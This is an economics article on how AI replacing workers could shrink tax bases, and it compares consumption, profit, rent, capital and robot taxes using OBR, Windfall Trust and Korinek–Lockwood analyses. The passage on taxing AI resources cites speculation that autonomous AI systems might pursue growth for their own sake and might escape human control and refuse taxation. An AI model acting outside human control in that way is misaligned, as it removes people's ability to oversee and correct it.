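Suppose a British law firm stops hiring paralegals and pays an American company for AI instead. The firm deducts the fee from its profits, so Britain collects corporation tax only on what the firm saves after paying the fee. The fee becomes income for the American company, and Britain may not be able to tax it. *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, from the non-profit Windfall Trust, argues that the largest digital multinationals already pay well below the OECD average rate of 20.2 per cent. An international agreement on a minimum tax on corporate profits could have helped, but President Trump rejected it, as the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* notes.

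Dynan and colleagues suggest that even profits that stay in the US may yield less tax than expected. They estimate that the US government taxes income from new investments at only about 10 per cent when those investments earn just enough to cover their funding costs. It taxes income from existing assets and unusually high profits at about 28 per cent. They assume that AI's income will be split equally between the two kinds, which gives an average rate of 19 per cent, and lower that to 15 per cent to allow for evasion.

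Changing one assumption at a time in the OBR's scenario gives very different losses:

| Assumption | Net loss, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| OBR's scenario | 3.8 |
| Extra profits taxed at 15%, not 27% | 6.2 |
| Companies book half of the extra profits abroad | 6.5 |
| Companies book all of the extra profits abroad | 9.2 |

These figures keep GDP the same, although payments to foreign AI suppliers count as imports and would reduce it.

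Some countries would gain tax revenue if income shifted from wages to profits. Ireland might be one of them, because it collects a lot of corporation tax from multinationals that book profits there. But *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, from the Irish research institute ESRI, warns that the country's heavy reliance on taxing labour may become harder to sustain.

The profits might also never appear. Price and Suresh consider a case where many companies can offer highly capable AI at close to its running cost. Competitors would undercut one another, and the saving on wages would go to customers as lower prices. People would be able to buy more, but the government can't charge corporation tax on lower prices. It would collect some VAT or sales tax when customers spent the money they saved. If prices fell across the economy, tax receipts could fall in cash terms even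 with output unchanged, while the government's debts stayed the same.

### The Windfall Trust's estimates

*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a Windfall Trust paper by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average OECD country under six scenarios. It combines the effects of the shift from wages to profits, the profits that go to foreign companies, and the gains that reach consumers as lower prices or free services.

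Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat under the most favourable assumptions and falls by up to 15 per cent under the least favourable. With support for displaced workers included, the government ends up as much as 28 per cent worse off, even though the assumed spending is fairly modest.

The Financial Times describes a mild scenario in which AI displaces 12 per cent of workers, including translators, junior developers and paralegals, but domestic companies and consumers keep most of the productivity gains. The net effect is close to neutral. Deric Cheng, one of the researchers, called it "a little less disruptive than we might have expected".

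The formula makes that result plausible. If Britain lost 12 per cent of its wages, 4.8 per cent of GDP would move to profits and the government would lose about 0.9 per cent of GDP in tax. That is 2.4 per cent of its revenue, so the economy would have to be only about 2.5 per cent larger to make up for it.

The worst result, a 15 per cent loss of tax revenue, is much harder to reach. In Britain it would be about 5.7 per cent of GDP. If the only cause were wages becoming domestic profits, 30 of the 40 points of GDP that now go to wages would have to shift within a decade. If none of the profits were taxable, a shift of about 12 points would be enough. The Windfall Trust's most pessimistic scenario must therefore depend heavily on money leaving the tax system. Most countries host no major AI companies, and they should probably worry more about losing taxable profits than about the gap between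 their tax rates on wages and profits.

Ieong and colleagues don't present their results as predictions, and they expect the effect to vary a lot between countries. They publish an interactive simulator so that readers can change the assumptions.

### Supporting people who lose their jobs

If the 28 per cent and 15 per cent figures come from the same scenario, support for displaced workers could cost the government nearly as much as the lost taxes. For low-paid workers, support would be almost the whole cost. In the example above, replacing a worker on £30,000 costs the government £190 a year in tax. If that person then claims £8,000 a year in benefits, the total cost is £8,190 a year.

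American studies also find that support for displaced workers makes a large difference. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, cites modelling by the Budget Lab, a Yale research centre, in which AI reduces the annual US deficit by 1.6 per cent of GDP under favourable assumptions about productivity. The reduction halves to 0.8 per cent once the model accounts for labour-market disruption. *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) reports a similar warning from the Budget Lab that the debt problem goes away only if Washington abandons displaced workers.

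How long people need support depends on what work they find next. Dynan and colleagues cite research on American telephone operators who were replaced by mechanical switches in the last century. Ten years later, the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. A worker who moves from a £50,000 job to a £30,000 one may need no benefits, but the government collects thousands of pounds less in tax every year.

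Price and Suresh simulate a transition in which AI displaces 10 per cent of the American workforce. They estimate that the shock to federal revenue would be equivalent to that of a recession, even if the displaced workers found new jobs with similar pay.

### Can growth make up for it?

In the OBR's scenario, AI halves the wage share without making the economy any larger. This is strange because firms would adopt AI on that scale to produce more or cut costs, which would probably make the economy grow faster.

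For tax revenue to match the baseline, GDP in 2075-76 would have to be about 11 per cent larger than the OBR assumes, which requires about 0.23 percentage points of extra growth a year for 45 years. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and its alternatives range from less than 0.1 to 0.8. Its baseline may already include some of this growth. Still, AI capable of replacing half of all paid work would surely add more than 0.2 points a year.

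Iselin and Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale project that rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion, or 3.3 per cent, to US federal revenue in 2030 (TaxProf Blog, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, 2026). The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, so the shift towards capital would cost the government about as much as its net gain.

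The added revenue would still be small next to the deficit. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the $216 billion with the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office projects for that year. It also reports that a slow AI boost to growth would barely change federal revenue.

Dynan and colleagues look 30 years ahead. In their most disruptive scenario, AI makes GDP about 35 per cent larger, raises unemployment by 2 percentage points and takes another 4 per cent of adults out of the labour force. All the extra income goes to the owners of capital in the top fifth of households.

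| US federal debt after 30 years | % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office projection | 175 |
| Rapid AI growth, all gains to capital | 126 |
| Rapid AI growth, gains shared between capital and labour in the top fifth | 81 |

Federal debt is now 101 per cent of GDP. If capital gets all the gains from AI, the budget still improves a great deal, but debt keeps growing faster than the economy. If labour shares in the gains, debt falls below that share of GDP.

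This is optimistic in two ways. Dynan and colleagues don't estimate the cost of supporting displaced workers, or the tax lost when existing wages turn into profits. Much of the improvement comes from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. In their mildest scenario, AI reduces debt by 39 per cent of GDP, of which lower spending accounts for 30 points and higher tax revenue for only 2. They point out that Congress has usually let most kinds of spending grow as fast as the economy, so part of the gain may not happen.

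*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP within ten years. But the shift from labour to capital, higher public spending and higher interest rates could together cancel out more than half the gain. Spending could rise because people live longer and draw pensions for longer, displaced workers claim more support, and an AI arms race increases defence budgets.

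All three groups of economists expect fast AI growth to help the US budget, though by much less than ordinary growth would. The United States is also an unusually favourable case, because many of the companies that would earn the profits are American.

### The case that the tax base is safe

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from the think tank ITIF, makes its case with a simple model of the United States in which workers receive 57 per cent of income and the government collects $4.7 trillion in tax. With normal growth, revenue rises to about $4.9 trillion the next year. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion instead, the labour share would have to drop to about 52 per cent that year. For revenue to stay below that level, the share would have to fall to about 47 per cent in the second year and 21 per cent by the tenth.

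ITIF's arithmetic is right, but its test is too easy to pass because it compares future revenue with what the government collects now, without adjusting for growth or inflation. Its results imply that the economy grows by about 4.5 per cent a year, including inflation. By the tenth year, the government would need far more than $4.7 trillion just to provide the same services.

By this standard, even the OBR's scenario leaves the tax base intact. Although wages fall to 20 per cent of GDP, British tax revenue would still be about three-quarters higher after inflation in 2075-76 than in 2030-31. But the OBR expects public spending apart from debt interest to rise from 40 to 49 per cent of GDP over the same period, mostly because of health care and pensions, so the government would be much less able to pay its bills despite the higher revenue.

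A slow, lasting fall is a better test. In ITIF's model, each point off the labour share reduces revenue by about 1 per cent. If the share fell by half a point a year, its method would give:

| Year | Labour share | Revenue at a steady 57% | Revenue with the fall | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | $4.7 trillion | $4.7 trillion | none |
| 10 | 52% | $7.3 trillion | $6.9 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
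| 20 | 47% | $11.3 trillion | $10.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

Revenue never falls in dollars, so ITIF wouldn't count this as erosion. But after 20 years the government would collect a tenth less than if the labour share had stayed steady.

Two other simplifications in ITIF's model roughly cancel out. It uses a tax rate on labour of only 17 per cent, which understates the loss, and it leaves out the extra tax on profits that replace wages, which overstates it. The resulting loss of 17 cents for each dollar no longer paid in wages is close to the OBR's 19 pence in the pound.

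ITIF's historical argument is stronger than its model. The US labour share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023, while computers and the internet spread. Workers who lost jobs to those technologies usually found others, some in new occupations. ITIF expects AI to follow the same pattern.

### What robots did to tax revenue in Europe

The OBR draws on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu to explain how AI could change the labour share. If AI does tasks that people used to do, the labour share tends to fall. If it makes workers more productive, their wages rise, but so do the returns to the owners of AI, so the share could rise or fall. AI may also create new tasks that need people, which would raise the share.

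Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, in *Automation and taxation*, looked for the effects of earlier automation on tax revenue. They compared 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016, using the number of industrial robots and amount of computing equipment each had per hour worked. They accounted for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year.

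Before 2008, countries with more robots collected less tax. An increase of one standard deviation in robots per hour, a typical difference within the data, was associated with a fall of about 7 per cent in total tax and about 11 per cent in taxes on capital. The article gives these falls as 0.07 and 0.12 per cent, which looks like a mistake because the underlying estimates are in logarithms and imply the larger figures.

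After 2007 the link between robots and lower revenue disappeared. Industries with more robots employed slightly fewer people, but their total wage bills didn't fall, apparently because the remaining workers earned more. Computing equipment was weakly associated with lower total tax revenue throughout the period. Hötte and colleagues conclude that it is short-sighted to worry about public budgets based only on the early years of a technology.

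This is fairly reassuring, but it doesn't prove that robots did no harm. Hötte and colleagues describe their results as associations because they couldn't rule out that economic conditions led countries to buy robots. The results also differ from the formula, which predicts less revenue from wage taxes and more from taxes on profits. The clearest fall was in taxes on capital, and income from both wages and capital fell.

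One result does support the formula. Among countries and years with the same output, a 1 per cent rise in total wages was associated with 0.46 per cent more tax revenue, while a 1 per cent rise in capital income was associated with almost no change in revenue. If AI did reduce total wages, European governments probably couldn't count on taxes on profits to replace much of the lost revenue.

Robots mostly replaced manual work in factories that already relied heavily on machines. AI can do office work that nobody had automated before, and the OBR cites research suggesting that, because of this, AI could affect the labour share differently from robots.

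### What the latest data show

AI hasn't yet caused mass unemployment. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* cites a US unemployment rate of 4.4 per cent and describes the labour market as strong but softening. Hiring for entry-level office jobs has slowed, but Muresianu thinks there is only weak evidence that AI is the main cause. Muresianu wrote the paper for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that generally favours lower taxes.

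Forecasts for the next decade are more mixed. The OBR estimates that AI could replace the work of about 10 per cent of Britain's labour force over ten years and help another 30 per cent do theirs. By the formula, if the displaced workers found no other jobs and everything else stayed the same, losing a tenth of all wages would cost about 0.8 per cent of GDP in tax, about as much as fuel duty raises now.

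The US labour share has fallen to a record low. The official measure for American businesses was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Fortune, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 per cent, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Popular Information). It probably fell again in the third quarter, because a closely related measure fell at an annual rate of 2.9 per cent (*Business Sector*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database).

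Most of the fall in the labour share since 2000 came before generative AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. The recent drop coincides with a productivity boom in which output has grown faster than pay. AI may well be contributing to the drop, but the labour share also moves with the business cycle, and the causes can't yet be separated using the data.

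The size of the long-term fall in labour's share also depends on the measure. Muresianu points out that labour's share of net income, after subtracting depreciation and production taxes, has stayed at around 70 per cent since 1940. Depreciation is the value that equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete, and computers and software lose value quickly. As firms use more of them, a larger part of GDP goes on replacing them, and workers and shareholders can both get a smaller share. Firms can deduct this cost from their taxable profits, so the government gets no extra profit tax to make up for the lost tax on wages. An economy full of AI chips that need replacing every few years would have the same problem on a larger scale.

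The shift of income away from wages since 2000 should have reduced federal revenue by about 1.4 per cent of GDP, if businesses produce three-quarters of GDP and the government loses 17 cents for each dollar that leaves wages, as in ITIF's model. Yet Dynan and colleagues find no trend in federal revenue as a share of GDP over the past six decades. They note that Congress has generally acted to keep that share roughly stable. Incomes also became more unequal over the same years, which tends to raise revenue under a progressive income tax.

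Congress had 25 years to adjust to that 11-point fall. The share fell by about one point in the nine months between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would fall another 11 points in a little over eight years, but three quarters of data are far too few to show that the pace will continue.

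## Could taxes on consumption, profits and capital replace wage taxes?

A government that loses wage tax revenue can instead tax the money that firms save on wages, through taxes on consumption, profits or capital.

Korinek and Lockwood argue that the best choice depends on how much of the economy AI has taken over. They expect the main tax to change twice:

| Economy | Wage taxes | Consumption taxes | Capital taxes |
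|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main role | Supporting role | Supporting role |
| AI does the work, people do the consuming | None | Main role | Supporting role |
| AI does the work and absorbs most of the output | None | None | Main role |

The last two rows describe AI that can do essentially all paid work. Korinek and Lockwood accept that people may still want some things made by humans, in which case wage taxes would shrink without disappearing. Their formula for the most that a flat wage tax can raise is:

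maximum revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + e × labour share)

Here e measures how strongly people change their working hours when their take-home pay changes. If e is 0.5 and the labour share is 60 per cent, the maximum revenue is 46 per cent of output. If the labour share falls to 20 per cent, the maximum is 18 per cent. The government would need a tax rate of 91 per cent to raise that much. Britain's income tax and National Insurance raise about 18½ per cent of GDP at far lower rates.

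### Why tax spending instead of saving?

Economists usually advise against taxing the normal return on capital, the minimum that investors require, because such a tax grows heavier the longer someone saves. Suppose someone saves £10,000 at 4 per cent a year above inflation, and the government taxes that return at 25 per cent:

| Years until the saver spends the money | Without the tax | With the tax | Share lost |
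|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £14,802 | £13,439 | 9% |
| 30 | £32,434 | £24,273 | 25% |
| 50 | £71,067 | £43,839 | 38% |

A consumption tax takes the same share whether people spend their money now or later, so it gives nobody a reason to spend sooner. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government could replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and leave some people better off and nobody worse off. But the proof requires that people's earning power never changes and that everyone can borrow freely. Most people earn more at 45 than at 20, and many can't borrow much, so some would probably lose from the switch.

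A consumption tax also continues to raise revenue when wages fall. Korinek and Lockwood show that a steady 25 per cent tax on consumption has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent levy on existing wealth. People who live on dividends or past savings therefore pay it too. It can also cover foreign companies' sales. For example, a British household pays VAT on an American chatbot subscription wherever the company books its profits.

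### How high would a consumption tax have to be?

American governments collect about 25 per cent of GDP in tax, and Americans consume about two-thirds of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood use these figures to work out the rate at which a consumption tax could replace every other tax:

25% ÷ 66.7% = 37.5%

With a 37.5 per cent consumption tax, a meal that costs $20 before tax would cost $27.50. Britain collects about 38 per cent of GDP in revenue, so it would need a rate of 57 per cent to raise the same amount from consumption alone, if its people consumed about two-thirds of output.

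A government would rarely have to replace all of its wage tax revenue. In the OBR's severe scenario, pay falls from 40 to 20 per cent of GDP and Britain loses tax worth 3.8 per cent of GDP. On the same assumption about consumption, a further 5.7 per cent tax on everything people consume would cover that loss.

Britain doesn't charge VAT on everything, though. A 20 per cent tax on two-thirds of output would raise about 13 per cent of GDP, but VAT, with a standard rate of 20 per cent, raises 7 or 8 per cent. At that yield, the standard rate would have to rise to about 30 per cent. The government could instead charge VAT on more things, but many of the untaxed ones, such as most food, are necessities. The United States would have to create a national consumption tax.

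### Who pays when wages are low?

The 37.5 per cent tax makes up about 27 per cent of the price a shopper pays. Suppose it is the only tax, and compare three households before and after the government uses some of the money to pay each of them £5,000 a year. The two poorer ones spend the payment, and the shareholder saves it:

| Household | Income | Spending | Tax, % of income | Tax minus the payment, % of income |
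|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced worker on benefits | £10,000 | £10,000 | 27% | −9% |
| Worker | £30,000 | £30,000 | 27% | 15% |
| Wealthy shareholder | £1,000,000 | £200,000 | 5% | 5% |

With a consumption tax alone, someone who has lost their job pays more than a quarter of their benefits in tax. A government could raise benefits in line with the higher prices, but that would give back part of the revenue. Korinek and Lockwood's model pairs the tax with an equal cash payment to everyone, which solves the problem for the displaced worker. The shareholder still pays a smaller share of income than the ordinary worker, because the £800,000 of savings isn't taxed until someone spends it, possibly an heir decades later.

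*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) suggests one answer, which is to tax each household on its income minus its savings, at rates that rise with spending. The shareholder would then pay a high rate on most of the £200,000. Pensioners would have a different complaint, because many of them paid income tax when they earned their savings and would pay tax again when they spent them.

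In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the published comment on their paper, Weinzierl (2025) agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes. Weinzierl thinks the change will be fairly easy, since most rich countries already have a VAT and American tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Weinzierl sees supporting people who no longer have jobs as the harder problem, doubts that a large basic income would help societies cope, and would rather use the revenue to subsidise work, including meaningful tasks that are unpaid today.

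Korinek and Lockwood partly address this concern. They say the government should make payments conditional on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as contact with others or structure in their days. Economic theory can't settle this disagreement, which is about how people would live without jobs.

### What if people no longer consume most of the output?

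A consumption tax depends on people consuming a large part of what the economy produces. To raise 25 per cent of output, the government would need these rates:

| Share of output that people consume | Consumption tax needed |
|---|---|
| 67% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 62.5% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 10% | 250% |

Consumption could shrink this much if AI companies reinvested nearly all their earnings in data centres and power plants. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the companies' owners might already be too rich to want to spend more, or that autonomous AI systems running companies might pursue growth for its own sake. Ordinary corporation tax would also raise little, because companies can deduct much of the cost of their investments.

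Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' resources directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because whatever the government takes for people to consume now can't grow into more later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is:

tax rate = 1 − β

β is the weight people give to wellbeing next year compared with wellbeing this year. If β is 0.96, which is a common estimate, the government should take 4 per cent a year. More impatient people should choose a higher rate.

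Suppose AI systems own £100 billion of resources, and these grow by 20 per cent a year after the systems' own spending but before tax. People would receive:

| Tax rate | First year | 10 years later | 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £4.8 billion | £19.8 billion | £335 billion |
| 11% | £13.2 billion | £25.5 billion | £95 billion |
| 20% | £24.0 billion | £16.0 billion | £7 billion |

At 20 per cent, the government takes more each year than the resources grow, so the payments decline. The 4 per cent rate applies to all the resources and not only to the year's income, so in the first year it takes £4.8 billion of a £20 billion gain, or 24 per cent.

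The 11 per cent rate is Korinek and Lockwood's own estimate for the same growth and β, assuming people are less willing to wait for a much richer future. Changing that one assumption nearly triples the best rate, so the model is more useful for understanding the choice than for setting a tax.

It also assumes that the AI systems pay whatever they owe. Weinzierl asks why AI outside human control would allow people to tax it, and suspects that taxation wouldn't mean much in that world. If people still control AI, Weinzierl worries less than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital, because slightly lower investment would matter little when the economy is producing so much.

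### Taxing only the excess profit

Long before AI reaches that point, a government could tax economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. Suppose two projects cost £100 million each, and investors will fund a project only if it leaves them at least £8 million a year:

| Project | Yearly profit | Left after a 50% tax on all profit | Left after a 50% tax on profit above £8 million |
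|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant AI service | £30 million | £15 million | £19 million |
| Ordinary data centre | £10 million | £5 million | £9 million |

The tax on all profit raises £15 million from the AI service, but nobody builds the data centre. The tax on rent raises £12 million, and investors fund both projects.

Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on economic rents to become more valuable as labour's share of income falls. Besides monopoly profits, they list rents from land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can copy. Rents from AI could be enormous if a few companies dominate the industry, but there will be little AI rent to tax if competition pushes prices down to cost.

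Corporation tax is already partly a tax on rent, because companies can deduct the cost of their investments. If a company spends £100 million on chips, deducts the full cost at once and pays tax at 25 per cent, the deduction saves it £25 million, so the chips cost it £75 million after tax. If they earn £105 million over the next year and are then worthless, the company pays £26.25 million in tax and keeps £78.75 million. That is a 5 per cent return on its £75 million, the same as it would have earned without any tax.

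Suppose the company borrowed the £75 million at 5 per cent. It can also deduct the £3.75 million of interest, saving another £0.94 million in tax. A project that should only break even then makes a profit at taxpayers' expense. Korinek and Lockwood note that tax systems can subsidise debt-financed investment in this way, and that the textbook tax on rent allows no deduction for interest.

High profits aren't always rent, however. An investor might put £10 million into each of ten AI start-ups. If nine fail and one pays back £110 million, the overall return is 10 per cent. But if the government takes half of the winner's £100 million gain and gives nothing back for the nine failures, the investor is left with £60 million of the £100 million invested and probably won't try again. A fair tax on rent would refund part of the losses, which governments find difficult to do.

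### The case for taxing profits and capital more heavily

Some economists think governments should tax capital more without waiting to separate rents from normal returns. In *Future tax challenges in an AI-driven economy*, Bastani and Waldenström argue that a rising capital share would justify higher capital taxes just to maintain revenue, because governments tax capital income less than wages. They don't see a clear shift towards capital across the OECD yet. In *AI has entered the workforce*, Nedelkoska (2026) goes further and calls for taxing technology profits instead of people, arguing that welfare states that depend on salaries will need a fundamental redesign.

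Most countries tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, even though standard theory advises against taxing the normal return. Weinzierl thinks they do so partly because these taxes make the economic system seem legitimate. People who have lost their jobs to AI may not accept a system in which AI's owners pay little tax, even if economists can show that the system produces more.

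Capital gains taxes are a weak way to tax those owners, because most countries tax a rise in share prices only when the owner sells. Someone whose AI shares gain £10 million can keep them, borrow against them to live on, and owe no tax on the gain. A yearly wealth tax would avoid this problem, but the government would have to value private companies every year and some owners would have to sell shares to pay. Bastani and Waldenström prefer taxes on income from capital.

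The main economic objection is that higher taxes on capital discourage investment. ITIF makes this argument, and Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing AI infrastructure in the near term for a similar reason. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which develops AI and would gain if that advice were followed. According to the disclosure, Anthropic had no input into the analysis, and the advice follows from mainstream theory that predates the company by decades.

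### Can profits and capital move away?

Bastani warns in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that capital would flee if countries separately raised taxes on it enough to offset a large fall in labour's share of income, and he doubts that they will coordinate. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor quoted in the same article, replies that high-tax countries already have most of the world's economic activity, and that companies which reinvest have little taxable income anyway. But rich countries may attract companies despite their taxes, because they have good infrastructure and many customers.

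Companies can move profits on paper more easily than they can move a data centre. Since 2024, many countries have applied a global minimum tax (Pillar Two) to limit this profit shifting. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* explains that the tax applies to multinationals with revenue above €750 million and sets a floor of 15 per cent in each country where they operate. If a group books €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, it owes roughly another €10 million. That country can collect the top-up itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

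President Trump withdrew the United States from the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025. A year later, 147 countries and jurisdictions approved a compromise. EY (2026) reports that, for financial years starting in 2026 or later, American groups are exempt from top-up taxes that their home country or third countries would collect, because the United States has its own minimum tax rules. They still owe any top-up tax charged by the country where they book the profit. American groups make up nearly a quarter of the companies covered by the minimum tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power*. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer the compromise to abandoning the tax.

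This exemption matters for AI because many of the leading companies are American. If one of them books its British customers' fees in Ireland, Ireland can tax the profit at 15 per cent and Britain gets nothing from it. If it books the fees in a country with no top-up tax, only the United States can collect a minimum tax on the profit, under its own rules.

Early evidence suggests that the minimum tax works, within limits. The OECD (2026) estimates that it will reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 per cent and raise global corporate tax revenue by 3.2 to 5.4 per cent a year. The OECD also found no significant fall in investment or employment at the affected companies in 2024. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* reached this result by comparing groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. The comparison is sensible, but it covers only one year, and groups near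 the threshold are far smaller than the largest technology companies.

Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* reports that the OECD once expected the global minimum tax to bring a revenue gain of 6.5 to 8.1 per cent and now estimates only 2.4 to 3.4 per cent for 2024. About 55 of the original 140 jurisdictions have started to apply the tax. Comparing a first year with a long-run forecast is a little unfair, but the OECD's new long-run estimate is also well below the old one.

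Some of the gain goes to the places where companies had been booking profits. Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals are leaving the island because of the higher tax, as quoted in Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026). An Oxford tax specialist in the same article expects companies to wait longer before they decide how to respond.

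The extra revenue from the minimum tax is small compared with wage taxes. Corporate tax supplies about 12 per cent of tax revenue in the average OECD country, so raising corporate tax revenue by 3.2 to 5.4 per cent would add about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent to total tax revenue. Wage taxes supply roughly 40 to 45 per cent. If wage tax revenue fell by a tenth, the minimum tax would replace between a tenth and a seventh of the loss.

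A minimum rate of 15 per cent also does little to protect a country that wants a much higher one. In the OBR's scenario, Britain would have to tax the extra profits at 46 per cent, rather than 27, to avoid losing any revenue. At a 25 per cent rate, a company with £1 billion of profit saves £100 million if it can book that profit in a 15 per cent country. At 46 per cent it saves £310 million. That is more than the £250 million it could have saved by using a zero-tax haven before the minimum existed, with Britain's rate at 25 per cent.

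The evidence therefore supports a modest rise in profit taxes more than a large one. Governments could raise rates further if they agreed on a higher minimum rate, but they have struggled to keep the current one.

### Owning the shares instead

A government can also receive part of AI's profits by owning shares in the companies that earn them. It could hold those shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like the one Norway built from its oil revenue. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments start investing some of their tax revenue in AI companies before wages fall.

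To cover the OBR's figure for lost revenue, 3.8 per cent of GDP, by paying out 4 per cent of its value each year, the fund would need shares worth 95 per cent of GDP. Britain could build a fund of that size in about 43 years by saving 1 per cent of GDP a year, somewhat more than fuel duty raises now, if the shares returned 5 per cent a year above inflation and the economy grew by 1.5 per cent a year.

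Share prices already include the profits investors expect, so the fund pays full price for AI's expected gains. If investors want a 5 per cent return and expect a company to pay out £5 million a year indefinitely, its shares will cost about £100 million. A government that borrows the £100 million at 3 per cent gains £2 million a year on average, but bears the loss if the company fails.

The fund does best when AI turns out to be more profitable than investors expected. If the same company ends up paying £15 million a year, the fund gets three times the income it paid for. Korinek and Lockwood value this as insurance, because AI profits would probably be highest in the same years that wage taxes were falling. The insurance gets more expensive once everyone expects AI to replace workers, because share prices will then rise.

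Instead of buying shares, a government could require companies to issue it new ones for free. If it ended up with a tenth of a company's shares, the existing owners would lose a tenth of the company's value. Economists like one-off levies on existing wealth because nobody can undo an investment already made, but Korinek and Lockwood note that such levies resemble expropriation, and investors would worry about the next one. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss schemes that give citizens shares directly, and voluntary arrangements such as windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits.

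For a country with few AI companies of its own, a state investment fund has an advantage over corporation tax because it can buy foreign shares. Britain can't tax most of an American company's profits, but it can own part of the company and receive dividends wherever it reports its profits. But owning a large stake would give ministers a financial reason to regulate AI companies less strictly.

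## Would a tax on robots, computing or AI use work better?

Taxes on spending and profits treat AI like any other business. Several politicians, and some people who run AI companies, would rather tax the technology itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University paper, covers proposals ranging from data centre water fees to robotaxi taxes. The proposals most closely tied to lost jobs would tax machines, computing hardware, AI use or layoffs.

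| Tax | What it measures | Who pays | How the government would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Machines that replace workers, or spending on them | Employers | Company accounts |
| Compute tax | AI chips or computing time | Data centre operators | Chip sales and imports |
| Token tax | Tokens a model processes, or the bill for them | AI companies | Invoices and usage records |
| Levy on displaced jobs | Workers laid off because of AI | Employers | Payroll records, and the reason for each layoff |

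### Robots and layoffs

A robot tax is hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the think tank American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026). An inspector can count welding arms, but an automated warehouse could count as one robot or a thousand, and software that replaces a clerk isn't a machine.

A government can avoid having to count robots by taxing what companies spend on automation, or by giving them a smaller tax break for it. South Korea chose the smaller tax break. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, August 2017) reported that the government planned to reduce the corporate tax deduction for automation equipment. The cut took effect in 2018, but small companies kept the old rate.

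Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, used the change as a natural experiment. Investment in automation fell sharply in industries where many companies lost part of the credit, and the affected companies hired more people. Companies short of cash cut their investment overall. Those with enough cash bought fewer robots, hired more workers and moved money into more productive uses, which suggests the credit had led them to buy too many robots.

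ITIF (2026), which opposes robot taxes, reports from the same study that Korean industries installed 28 per cent fewer robots than their Japanese counterparts after the credit for large companies fell from 7 to 3 per cent. Co-author Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, describes a smaller cut in the credit, of 2 per cent. Even with ITIF's figures, the cut would have raised the after-credit cost of a 100 million won robot from 93 million to 97 million won, or about 4 per cent. A 28 per cent difference in installations is a surprisingly strong response to that. Some companies may have bought robots early to beat the deadline, and Japanese purchases may have risen for unrelated reasons.

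The evidence on jobs is weaker. Holtmann and colleagues found that affected companies increased employment, but ITIF says the average effect was statistically insignificant. The experiment also provides little support for robot taxes as a source of revenue, because a tax raises little money if buyers respond this strongly to a small change in price.

A levy on displaced jobs would charge employers for each worker they replace with automation. Ramzanali lists two versions, a layoff tax and a displaced worker surcharge. The government can count layoffs from payroll records, but only the employer knows why it made them, and it would have an incentive to blame weak sales instead of automation. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes bills in Congress that would require large employers to disclose AI-related layoffs and would improve federal tracking of them.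 These measures would give a levy better data, though the data would still depend largely on what employers report.

A levy also misses jobs that are never created. Suppose an insurer with 100 claims handlers replaces 50 of them with software and pays the levy. A new rival that starts with 50 handlers and the same software pays nothing. The insurer could also avoid the levy by not hiring new handlers when existing ones retire.

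### Computing power

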